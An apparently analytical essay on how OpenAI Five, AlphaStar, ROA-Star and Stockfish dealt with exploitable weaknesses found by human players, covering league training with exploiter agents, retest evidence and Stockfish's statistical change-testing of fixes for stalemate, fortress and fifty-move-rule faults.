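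Invisibility is the clearest case of a known weakness that remained. PC Gamer had described it in August 2018, OpenAI was reportedly working on it, and the program then trained for another eight months. Berner and colleagues list a ban on invisibility only for the June 2018 matches, so the program presumably encountered it in self-play during most of that time. ONE Esports reports that Brockman still thought the program could learn to handle invisibility. By contrast, he called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training".

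### Brockman's claim about exploits

While the Arena was open, Brockman asked in Vice's *We Will Win* whether top teams could learn to beat the program consistently, and whether people could find exploits that would let even low-ranked teams beat it. Nobody had yet won twice in a row. After the event, GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quoted his conclusion that no one had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that affect hand-programmed bots.

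The results support the claim as he worded it. Fewer than 1% of the teams won, and the 115 winning players had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, far above an ordinary player's. OpenAI Five's loss rate also rose little as players shared what they had learned on Reddit and Discord. It had lost nine of its first 1,932 games (0.5%) when Vice reported on the event, although one of those losses was under investigation. It lost 33 of the remaining 5,325 (0.6%). If someone had found a trick that ordinary players could copy, the rate should have climbed much faster.

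The claim covers only the second of Brockman's questions. On the first, the team with ten wins is strong evidence that skilled players could beat the program consistently. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also credits a single team with ten of the 42 wins, and ONE Esports describes them as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Chance is a poor explanation given the program's overall loss rate of 1%, although this was the best run among more than 3,000 teams and the reports do not give the team's losses.

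The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them, so at most four of them won more than once. Engadget reported that three other teams each won three in a row, which does not fit these totals.

It is debatable whether the ten-win strategy was an exploit or just good Dota. Split-pushing also works against humans, and the winners were highly skilled. But a competent human team would normally try to defend its Ancient and look for invisible attackers, and OpenAI Five did neither reliably. A participant in gwern's thread pointed out that the restricted pool of 17 heroes did not include those best suited to split-pushing, so the strategy might have worked better in the full game.

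### Retirement and Rerun

None of the Arena losses led to a reported fix. OpenAI had announced on 15 April, three days before the Arena opened, that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor, and it ended the training run on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. In the Reddit thread, the team said that after beating OG it had little more to gain from competition and would use Dota 2 for research. OpenAI promised a technical analysis once it had reviewed the Arena results. The paper by Berner and colleagues, published in December, gives the totals but does not analyse how the winning teams won.

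According to the paper, OpenAI trained Rerun from May to July 2019 to measure how much time and computing surgery had saved, and did not present it as a repair. Rerun used the final versions of the game, network design and training code from the start. It took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second), compared with 820 for OpenAI Five. Training lasted about two months on 1,024 graphics processors and 51,200 ordinary processor cores. The petaflop/s-day figures cover only the computing that updated the network, which was about 30% of the cost of training. Most of the rest went on playing the games.

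Rerun won 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, but those games did not retest the Arena strategies. OpenAI stopped training Rerun at that point, although it was still improving. Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and humans, and their list of major matches against humans ends with OG. Rerun learned in the same environment, where scripts handled items and the courier, so any weakness caused by those scripts probably remained. It may have learned to deal with invisibility or split-pushing, but OpenAI reported no test of either.

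Training from scratch also revealed a problem that had not appeared in the original run. OpenAI Five had been given Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, late in that run without trouble. When the item was available from the start, agents got worse once they began to use it. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, agents kept improving.

An outsider would not need much hardware for a retest, since the developers wrote on Reddit that about 16 physical processor cores could run both the game and OpenAI Five. But OpenAI's 2019 documents include no trained network for either OpenAI Five or Rerun. OpenAI did publish replays of its games, which outsiders can use to study how the program played but not to test whether the Arena strategies would beat it again. The team had no plans to keep public access open. One developer said this was mainly because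 each of the game's frequent updates would leave the program further behind. A fair retest would therefore also need version 7.21d of Dota 2 and OpenAI's scripts.

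## AlphaStar after its defeat by MaNa

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind introduced AlphaStar and revealed that it had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each in private matches the previous December. MaNa then beat a new version of the program in a livestreamed game. DeepMind never reported a fix for the weakness he used. Instead, in October it published a training method meant to expose weaknesses in general, along with a new AlphaStar trained that way.

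### The live game

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout. They choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with different units and buildings. AlphaStar's games in December and January were all Protoss against Protoss on one map.

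During the live game, MaNa repeatedly raided AlphaStar's base with a warp prism, a flying transport. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) pointed out that AlphaStar responded the same way every time. A competent human would probably have changed the defence after a raid or two. MaNa could predict what AlphaStar's army would do whenever the transport appeared. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, calls this a blatant failure to manage units sensibly.

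The raids' contribution to the win is less clear. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* reported that AlphaStar started better and then blundered. The thread's opening report credits MaNa's careful scouting and his army of Immortals, which beat AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers (Protoss ground units, like Immortals). A few days later, the forum user deacon.frost wrote that MaNa had said in a video that dropping Immortals from the transport did not win him the game. These accounts are compatible if the raids mainly kept AlphaStar busy while MaNa built his army.

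The agents that beat MaNa in December received information about every visible unit on the map at once. The live version had to move a camera, as humans do, and could act only on what was on screen. It had trained for seven days, about half as long as the December agents.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the defeat: trouble with the camera, too little training, and an exploitable flaw that the December agents also had. He suspects the camera and the short training were mainly responsible. The live agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its forces, possibly because its camera showed only one place at a time. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the live agent, and they lost 94% of their internal games against the agents that beat MaNa.

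DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives some evidence against the camera explanation. The camera version was almost as strong as a version trained alongside it without a camera, and its estimated rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard was over 7,000. But that rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so it could not reflect this weakness if none of them raided as MaNa did.

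The December results don't rule out an older flaw either. TLO and MaNa faced a different agent in each of the ten games, so neither could find a weakness and use it again on the same opponent. DeepMind could have tested the explanations by having someone repeat MaNa's raids against both the December agents and the camera version, but it reported no such test.

### How league training works

DeepMind had already used a league in January. It saved copies of its agents as they trained and gave each new agent its own objective, such as beating one particular competitor. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a later league in which agents had fixed roles. The paper mentions the defeat by MaNa in a single clause and does not describe how he won.

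Training began with 971,000 replays of human games. For each race, a network learned to predict what a good player would do next. Twelve agents copied from these networks then improved by playing each other, and from time to time each added a frozen copy of itself to the league as an opponent for the others.

| Role | Number | Trains against | Adds a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
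| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and the whole league | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents only | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | The whole league | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | With 25% probability each time it adds a copy |

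The main agents, one for each race, were the ones that later played humans. They played 35% of their training games in ordinary self-play, 50% against frozen copies from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.

Exploiters only have to find a strategy that beats their targets, even if it would lose to every other agent. A main exploiter that succeeds restarts from the imitation network, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

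The league also needs a rule for choosing opponents, because a main agent could waste most of its games on old copies that it always beats. DeepMind called its rule prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent A meets a frozen copy B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The usual choice of f is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

so opponents that beat A more often get more games, and p controls how strongly. Suppose that p is 2 and the league contains three copies, which A beats in 95%, 80% and 30% of games. Their weights are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.49, so A plays 92% of these games against the copy it usually loses to. If A chose evenly among hundreds of copies, one exploiter with a winning strategy would have almost no effect on its training.

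An exploiter that loses nearly every game learns little, so when a main exploiter's chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older main agents. These opponents are chosen with the weighting f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of beating a given opponent, which favors evenly matched opponents.

TLO, by then an adviser to the project, showed a Rock Paper Shotgun reporter a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the research, attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters. His explanation is plausible, since an exploiter could win by attacking through such a gap. However, DeepMind chose the example, and nobody reported whether agents trained without exploiters left the gap open.

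### Measuring what the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution in smaller experiments, with shorter training and only Protoss against Protoss on one map.

| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three roles | 1,824 | 62% |

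The Elo column measures the strength of the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. By the paper's formula, a 284-point gap means the main agent from the full league should win about 76% of its games against one trained without exploiters.

Relative population performance measures how well a whole league does against another when each side chooses the best mixture of its agents. If M is the table of win rates between the two leagues, and a and b are the probabilities with which each side picks its agents, the score is

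aᵀMb

with a and b set so that neither side can gain by changing its own mixture. A high score means that a league can exploit its opponents without being easy to exploit in return.

Adding exploiters improved both measures, but neither is ideal for judging how well the main agent would withstand a human attacker. The test opponents for Elo included 20 league exploiters from a full training run, and a league with its own league exploiters had probably trained against similar play. Relative population performance counts exploiters as league members, so part of the gain could come from having more specialists to choose from, but only a main agent would play humans.

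A separate comparison supports the use of old opponents, because agents trained only by ordinary self-play became strong but forgot how to beat some earlier opponents. They reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of agents that also played frozen copies. But their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that used frozen copies.

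DeepMind also kept 17 test strategies out of the league's training, including an early attack with flying units and a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets near the opponent's base at the start of the game. It trained separate agents to use these strategies, and the main agents did steadily better against them over the 44 days of the full run. This resembles a retest against a fixed list of known strategies, but the paper does not give a result for each one or mention warp prism raids among its examples. The main exploiters also won less often as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become more robust.

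### The test on the European ladder

From July 2019, European players could agree to face AlphaStar on the ladder of Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, which matches players of similar skill using an Elo-like measure called MMR. Three versions of AlphaStar played there. The imitation networks played 30 games with each race and had an average MMR of 3,699, higher than 84% of players. A version with 27 days of league training played 60 games with each race and reached the top 0.5%.

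The final version trained for 44 days and then played another 30 games with each race. It was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. DeepMind placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and at Grandmaster level with all three races. This version used a camera and had tighter limits on how fast it could act, which TLO had approved as fair.

Grandmaster level is not superhuman. Korzekwa explains that the Grandmaster league is for the top 200 players in each region. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so a program ranked above 99.8% of them would still have roughly 180 players above it. The paper gives TLO's average rating as 6,336, which is higher than AlphaStar's with any race. By the paper's formula, AlphaStar would be expected to win about 46% of its games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg against a player with that rating.

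Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, as saying that he had not expected AI to "essentially be superhuman" in StarCraft so soon. The ladder ratings don't support that description. TLO praised the new limits, saying that AlphaStar's control of its units "doesn't feel superhuman".

Humans also had little chance in the test to learn an exploit and repeat it. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and the matchmaking system chose its opponents. For the final version, DeepMind used several accounts at once, partly to avoid identification. A player who found a weakness would not know that the opponent was AlphaStar and could not ask for a rematch. In OpenAI Five's Arena, by contrast, teams knew what they were playing and could return with the same strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how exploitable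 AlphaStar is under repeated play.

The anonymity was imperfect, and DeepMind stopped the test of the middle version early because players had begun to identify it. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat an opponent who had behaved oddly. When he watched the replay, he saw that the player never used control groups, the hotkeys with which skilled humans select several units at once. Other players posted dozens of replays of opponents with the same habit. Korzekwa looked through some of these and found that the suspected agents made the following mistakes:

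- They trapped themselves inside their own base with their own buildings.
- They crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy unit.
- They kept to a strategy that was not working.

Korzekwa thought these errors resembled the one MaNa had exploited, and he took them as a sign that the agents tended not to learn defences against such tactics. But he wrote in September, before DeepMind had published details of the test, and could not tell which version had played each game. This matters because mistakes by an imitation network would be weak evidence about league training.

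### Whether anyone repeated the raids

Vinyals and colleagues report no test in which anyone tried MaNa's warp prism raids on the final version, or deliberately repeated the mistakes from the ladder replays. Some ladder opponents may have used a warp prism, but in ordinary games, not to test whether the weakness had been fixed. It is also unclear whether any exploiter learned these raids during training, which would be the most direct reason to expect that the main agent learned a defence.

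The final version differed from the one MaNa beat in several ways. It had trained for 44 days instead of seven, played under new speed limits, and learned in a league with main and league exploiters. If it did handle the raids better, any of these changes might have been responsible. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019), MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses, but he did not name them.

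This case reaches the second grade at most on the scale of evidence used for the earlier programs. DeepMind reported a general remedy and measured its effect on other agents, but did not present it as a fix for the raids and published no retest.

### Later evidence from ROA-Star

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent published a modified form of league training called ROA-Star. Their paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, describes AlphaStar's main agent as "later found fragile to some uncommon counter-strategies". The footnote to this claim refers to the ladder replays that DeepMind had released. According to Huang and colleagues, the replays show Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, which AlphaStar rarely scouted well enough to detect. They also submitted a video of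 one such defeat.

The replays, which anyone can check, are good evidence that AlphaStar sometimes lost this way, but weaker evidence of how often it did. The footnote does not report how many cannon rushes AlphaStar faced, how many it stopped or which version was playing. That version probably wasn't an imitation network, since the ladder would rarely match one with a Grandmaster. A table elsewhere in the paper gives AlphaStar's record against amateurs in Protoss against Protoss as 11 wins and 3 losses. If the footnote refers to the same games, the claim is based on three defeats at most.

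The cannon rush was also one of DeepMind's 17 test strategies. The main agents may never have learned to stop it, or they may have learned to stop the test agent's version but not a human's.

Huang and colleagues built their own version of AlphaStar and found, as DeepMind had, that its exploiters won less often later in training. Unlike DeepMind, they thought the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses, because an agent that starts from an imitation network and explores freely is unlikely to find a strategy that beats a strong opponent. The falling win rate fits either explanation, but the ladder defeats suggest that some weaknesses remained for the exploiters to find.

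ROA-Star therefore gives most of its exploiters a particular strategy to follow. The researchers extracted 193 strategies from human replays and tracked how well the main agent carried out each one. They then trained two new kinds of exploiter:

- Exploitative exploiters use strategies with which the main agent wins most often. They start from a copy of the main agent and look for weaknesses in how it controls individual units.
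- Explorative exploiters use strategies that the main agent carries out poorly. They start from the imitation network and look for weaknesses in its overall plan.

Each exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset, so it has time to become good at that strategy. AlphaStar's method rewarded agents for coming close to a target build order, and an agent could earn much of the reward while leaving out the most important building. Explorative exploiters earn rewards only up to their first mistake and receive an extra training signal to correct it. In a test on six rarely used build orders, exploiters trained this way got the final item right between 50% and 80% of the time, while those trained with AlphaStar's reward never did.

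ROA-Star also rewards scouting. Viewers had noticed in January 2019 that AlphaStar hardly scouted. A forum poster, MadMod, suggested that this was because sending a unit away is an immediate disadvantage, while the information helps only an agent that has already learned to react to it. ROA-Star has a separate network that predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and the agent earns a reward when its scouting makes the prediction more accurate. Together, the prediction and the reward raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against one Stalker strategy, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other strategies.

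Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days, then tested the main agents of each against every agent in both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its worst opponent. The worst-case figures are more relevant to exploits, because a single opponent that nearly always wins may barely change the average.

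However, these figures do not apply directly to DeepMind's AlphaStar, whose original main agents trained for about 190 billion steps. At the speed of Tencent's hardware, ten days of training would cover about 9.5 billion steps, or 5% of that. The comparison is fair to both methods at that stage, but it can't show how exploitable the original AlphaStar agents were after 44 days.

### ROA-Star's games against professionals

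The human tests of ROA-Star were much better suited to finding exploits than AlphaStar's ladder games. Three professionals each played 20 games against it, all Protoss against Protoss on one map. They knew they were playing an AI, could study replays between games, and came back a week later for the second ten games. The researchers encouraged them to try different methods to find its weaknesses. Two also chose to be paid more for each win.

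ROA-Star won 12–8 against Cyan and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. Over two short matches, it won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could consistently beat it. In the submitted video, ROA-Star scouts and stops a professional's cannon rush.

ROA-Star was ahead of all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it, which the totals do not show. Since it finished level with Jieshi and MacSed, it must have lost most of its later games against them. Twenty games are also too few to show where the decline would have stopped. For a 10–10 record, the 95% interval for the underlying win rate is about 27% to 73%. The games were a serious attempt at adaptive testing by humans, but they tested a new program, so they could not establish whether AlphaStar's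 old weaknesses had gone.

### What DeepMind released

In its October announcement, DeepMind offered no further matches and wrote about future uses of the methods in "real-world domains". It released replays of every ladder game, as it had in January for the games against TLO and MaNa. The paper's supplementary files contain rating data, training pseudocode and a description of the network. The paper does not list the trained networks among the released materials.

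Outsiders can therefore look for mistakes in AlphaStar's recorded games, as Huang and colleagues did, but can't use these materials to play the original agents. Each agent ran on one high-end consumer graphics card, but rebuilding AlphaStar from the description would take far more hardware. DeepMind trained each of its twelve agents on 32 of Google's specialised TPU processors for 44 days, while each of ROA-Star's four agents used 64 graphics processors and 4,600 ordinary processor cores for 50 days. A rebuilt agent would also have its own weaknesses, so testing MaNa's raids against it would not show whether DeepMind's final version could stop them.

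## How chess engines deal with reported weaknesses

Unlike OpenAI and DeepMind, Stockfish's developers publish each change to their program with its test results, and anyone can rerun the old versions. Readers can therefore trace some weaknesses from the first complaint to a recent version.

Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish examines continuations to a certain depth, counted in single moves by either side, then repeats the search one move deeper each time until its time runs out. To save time, it discards moves that look unlikely to matter. A small neural network scores the position at the end of each line. A score of +1.00 means White is ahead by roughly a pawn, and 0.00 means the game should be a draw.

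### How Stockfish accepts a change

Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play a proposed new version of Stockfish against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the procedure. A change meant to make the engine stronger must first pass a test of short games, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. It must then pass a second test with six times as much time. Maintainers can still reject a change that passes both, and they expect a large benefit from any change that adds much complexity.

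Both stages use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the new version's strength. H0 puts it lower and H1 puts it higher. After each batch of games, the test updates a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H1 explains the results than H0 does. If the test counts wins, draws and losses, the ratio is

LLR = W ln(w₁/w₀) + D ln(d₁/d₀) + L ln(l₁/l₀)

where W, D and L are the numbers of wins, draws and losses, w₁ is the probability of a win if H1 is true, w₀ is the probability if H0 is true, and d and l are the same for draws and losses. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a file from the open-source Go program Leela Zero, contains this calculation. The change passes if the ratio reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits keep the risk of each kind of error near 5%, and a clearly good or bad change reaches one of them quickly.

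Fishtest refines this in two ways, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. It scores games in pairs, which have five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins. The two games start from the same opening with colours swapped, so an opening that favours White helps each version once. Fishtest also states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which is the average gain per game divided by the standard deviation of the results and multiplied by about 347. This makes the expected length of a test independent of how many games end in draws. If one treats the ratio as a random walk, as Fishtest does when it estimates Elo, it comes to approximately

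LLR ≈ N (b − a)(x − (a + b)/2) / 120,700

where N is the number of games, a and b are the two hypotheses, x is the measured difference, and 120,700 is the square of 347.4.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses in the table as the usual ones for Stockfish. The last column uses the same approximation, under which a change with true value x passes with probability 1 / (1 + 19^(−h)), where h = (2x − a − b) / (b − a).

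| Test | H0 | H1 | Chance that a change worth exactly zero passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, short games | 0 | 2 | 5% |
| Gain, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| No harm, short or long games | −1.75 | 0.25 | 90% |

Developers use the no-harm test for simplifications, which aim to remove code without losing strength. They may also use it for bug fixes, but only after discussing the fix with the maintainers and getting their approval. According to the guidelines, approval is needed because people might otherwise choose the easier test whenever they could.

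### Why rare faults are hard to measure

Stockfish's testing system works well for ordinary improvements. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1952* (2025), which reproduces Stockfish's change descriptions, records a search change that gained about 1.5 Elo. The change passed the short test after 77,664 games and the long test after 115,458.

A rare fault is much harder to detect. As an illustration, suppose that a fault costs Stockfish half a point in one game out of 10,000. The average loss is 0.00005 points per game, and its value in Elo is

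400 × log₁₀(0.50005 / 0.49995) ≈ 0.035

If results have a standard deviation of 0.3 points per game, the standard error after N games is 0.3/√N. Detecting a loss of 0.00005 points per game at two standard errors would then take (2 × 0.3 / 0.00005)², or 144 million, games. That is about 750 times as many as the search change needed for both its tests.

A repair for such a fault is effectively worth zero in the table above. It would pass both gain tests about once in 1,700 attempts, but both no-harm tests about four times in five. Whether a rare fault can be repaired therefore depends largely on getting approval to use the no-harm tests. Even with approval, a repair that slows the search enough to lose one point of normalised Elo would pass both no-harm tests only about one time in ten.

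The rate of one game in 10,000 also depends on the opponent. In Fishtest the opponent is the previous version of Stockfish, which reaches the faulty positions only by chance. A person who knew about the fault could steer towards those positions in every game, and the fault might then lower Stockfish's rating by far more than 0.035 Elo.

Fishtest lets testers replace the usual openings with a custom set, which would help. If games began from positions where the fault lost the engine half a point one time in ten, the test would need 144 games instead of 144 million, by the same arithmetic. This would show whether a repair works in those positions, but testers would still need the usual openings to check for harm elsewhere.

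The maintainers accept some losses in exchange for gains. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a set of parameter changes that passed two tests in very long games, although the new version measured 1.5 Elo weaker in short games, with a margin of error of 1.5. In that case, both the gain and the loss were measured in Elo. The benefit of fixing a fault that almost never arises in test games has no comparable measurement.

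### The stalemate blind spot

Stalemate is a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. A losing player can sometimes force it by giving away the last piece that can still move. Stockfish was slow to detect these forced draws. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025) reproduces the repair of 18 April 2025, in which the contributor pb00067 called the problem a "blindspot".

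Stockfish missed stalemates because of a shortcut in its search. At the end of each line, it runs a brief extra search, mainly of captures, so that it does not stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. This extra search did not check for stalemate, because checking every time would slow the engine and lower its Elo rating. The main search made the problem worse by discarding many of the sacrifices that force stalemate, since they look like simple losses of material.

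The repair had three parts:

1. The extra search now checks for stalemate when a player has just lost the last rook or queen and has only a king and pawns left. The check is cheap because it only has to look for king moves and pawn pushes.
2. The main search no longer discards a checking move that gives up the last mobile rook or queen, provided that a draw would suit the player making it and the move does not free a square for that player's king.
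3. Stockfish stores checkmates and stalemates in its memory of analysed positions as if it had found them by a deeper search. This stops a later, shallower search from overwriting a correct draw score.

According to pb00067, the third part of the repair was not essential. The repair was meant to stop Stockfish from losing or drawing games "in an awkward way" and was not expected to gain Elo.

The no-harm test took 401,556 long games. The repaired version won 101,612 and lost 101,776, 164 more than it won. That is about −0.14 Elo, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.5, or −0.31 in normalised Elo. The approximate formula gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 2.9, and Fishtest reported 2.94, just enough to pass. Under the gain test for short games, the same results would give −8.7 by the formula, well below the limit for rejection.

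Pairing the games reduces the standard deviation of these results from about 0.36 points per game to 0.23. Without pairing, the same precision would require more than twice as many games. Even with pairing, detecting the illustrative fault above would take about 85 million games.

The contributor who wrote the repair also retested known positions, using one processor thread so that the results would be repeatable. In one position, Black can draw by giving up a rook. Stockfish 16 found the move in under a second, 16.1 needed about a minute and a half, and 17.1 needed three minutes. The description reports the retest in little detail. It names a second position that benefits from the repair but gives no solving times for the repaired version.

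The repair itself needed correcting four months later. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2035* (2025) records that another developer, Stefan Geschwentner, fixed undefined behaviour (code whose result the programming language does not specify) in the part of the new stalemate check that decides whether a king or pawn can move. There is no sign that anyone searched for stalemate tricks that get around the repaired check.

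### Searches that get stuck

In a blocked position, opposing pawns stand face to face and neither side can make progress, even with extra pieces. If the weaker side can keep the stronger side out for good, the position is called a fortress. Humans often recognise a fortress at a glance because they can see there is nowhere to break through. An engine may find only that one side is a rook ahead in every line it searches up to its depth limit.

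In newer versions of Stockfish, some blocked positions also made the search seem to stop at a certain depth. On 30 January 2024, a user called PavelChess reported an endgame in which the search got stuck at depth 22, and suggested that the program might be in an infinite loop. The report became issue 5023 on GitHub, which hosts Stockfish's code, with the label "needs further analysis".

In March 2024, a participant in the Lichess forum thread *How deep can you analyse this FEN code?* tried several versions on the same position. In May 2025, Blass posted a different position in the thread *a bug in stockfish?*, with Black having a rook and four pawns against seven pawns but unable to break through. Other members of that forum tested it on more engines.

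| Position | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 5023 | Stockfish 11 | Reached the maximum depth of 99 and gave 0.00 |
| Issue 5023 | Stockfish 13 | Reached depth 50 within 26 seconds |
| Issue 5023 | Stockfish 16 | Reached depth 62 once, then stuck at 24 on a second try |
| Issue 5023 | Stockfish development version, March 2024 | Still at depth 13 on its main line after almost two minutes |
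| Blass's position | Stockfish 16 | Searched normally |
| Blass's position | Stockfish 17, 17.1 and development version, May 2025 | Stuck |

Blass's figures show that the search slows down abruptly. With one processor thread, Stockfish had examined 61,000 positions by the time it completed depth 17. Depth 18 brought the total to 5.9 million, and depth 19 was still unfinished after more than 40 minutes. A run with six threads did worse, getting no further than depth 13.

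These results also make it hard to say when the fault began. One tester blamed a change made after Stockfish 16, because 16 handled Blass's position, but that version had already got stuck on the issue 5023 position. Several causes may have produced the same symptom. In October 2025, a participant in the thread *Stockfish 14.10.2025 is a big improvement* (Uski, 2025) complained that the "search explosion problem" had become worse than in 17.1.

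The repair came on 30 November 2025, 22 months after PavelChess's report. Its author was again pb00067, who wrote that several similar versions had passed and that this was the simplest. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) gives the results of the no-harm tests, which took 126,368 short games and 114,786 long ones. These results are good evidence that the reported repair did no general harm. However, no published figures show that it worked, because the description does not report how deep the repaired version gets in the original position or in Blass's.

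### Whether an opponent could use a stuck search

A stuck search is mainly a nuisance for people who analyse games, because in a game Stockfish can still play the best move it has found so far. But Peter Martan, a participant in Blass's thread, had Stockfish play the position as Black against Leela Chess Zero, with 25 minutes per player plus five seconds per move. Stockfish spent 357 seconds on its first move and reached a depth of only 12. Its first seven moves took 1,479 seconds, almost all of its 25 minutes.

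The game was a draw anyway, because Black could not break through. In a less blocked position, an opponent might later profit from Stockfish's lack of time. Nobody in the thread tried to exploit this in a full game, where a person would have to reach such a position from the start without already being lost, which is much harder than setting one up on the board.

### Forks that look for fortresses

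People who care more about fortresses than about general strength can make their own version of Stockfish, called a fork. As early as 2010, zamar posted a fortress from a game Stockfish had played against itself (*Funny fortress position*). White had a queen against a rook and bishop, and Stockfish scored the position at about +4, although White could not break through.

Ten years later, another forum member ran the position on Black Diamond, a fork with fortress detection by Joe Ellis, who wrote the Crystal fork. Black Diamond's evaluation settled at 0.00 at depth 15, after a fifth of a second. Ellis explained that his method looks for lines in which the players repeat a cycle of moves. Crystal searches these lines further until it can resolve them, instead of stopping and scoring them by material, and it also changes the evaluation.

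The forum member Louis Zulli objected that this would come too late in a game. If the fortress first appears at the end of a long line, the engine has no search left to recognise it and will score it at +5, so it will never head for the draw. Ellis replied that Crystal extends the search at those points. He conceded that it could not do so for every cycle, because that would take too long, and away from the main line it does so only at shallow depths.

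Uri Blass suggested instead that the engine play a quick game against itself from the doubtful position and move its score towards zero if the game ended in a draw. Another member pointed out that a quick game may also end in a draw because the engine missed the only winning move. Blass accepted that the method would take a lot of computation, but thought it would still be useful as a second opinion when the normal score was +4.

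The extra searching must take time from other lines, so these forks probably lose some general strength. Ellis acknowledged the extra time but gave no figure for the loss in Elo. The only clearly documented drawback is the work of maintaining the code. In the forum thread *XI-r3 Release*, someone asked the developer of a related fork whether fortress detection was missing from the new release. He answered that it was in Black Diamond and had been "a little bit much to maintain".

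The results for Blass's 2025 position suggest that fortress detection is also easy to lose between versions, even in Crystal, a fork built to handle fortresses. Crystal 8 recognised the draw within seconds, but Crystal 9 kept evaluating the position as winning for Black. Martan found that Crystal 5 and 6 did not recognise the draw quickly either. An earlier offshoot of Crystal 5 gave 0.00 almost at once. It is unclear what changed between Crystal 8 and 9.

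### The fifty-move rule

In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest engine, in a blitz game with three minutes per player. The game lasted 271 moves, according to *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)* by michechess89. Nakamura closed the position and twice offered a rook for a less valuable piece. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* by SamCopeland explains that he aimed to get Rybka to evaluate its position as better, so that it would take too many risks to avoid a draw.

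Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn for fifty moves. Suppose an engine scores a blocked position at +1.5 in its favor. Once the fifty-move limit is within its search depth, every line without a capture or pawn move ends in a draw, scored as 0. Giving up a pawn restarts the count and leaves a score of perhaps +0.5, so the engine gives up the pawn. If the +1.5 was wrong because the position was a fortress, the engine has made a drawn position worse for nothing, and it may do the same again fifty moves later.

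The operator of Zappa, a rival engine, used the same weakness in a game against Rybka. According to the chess.com account *what a way to win*, Zappa had a fortress but no winning chances of its own. The operator still declined a draw because he expected Rybka to sacrifice a pawn as the limit approached. This weakness fits the definition of an exploit better than most of the other faults in this section, because a competent human in Rybka's place would have settled for the draw and because two different opponents used the weakness deliberately.

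It is unclear whether Rybka's developers ever fixed this weakness. Stockfish's source code contains a partial fix, which moves the evaluation towards zero as the number of quiet moves rises. This gradually reduces the engine's estimated advantage, and so its incentive to sacrifice a pawn to protect that advantage. The rule is crude because it also lowers the scores of positions that are actually winning.

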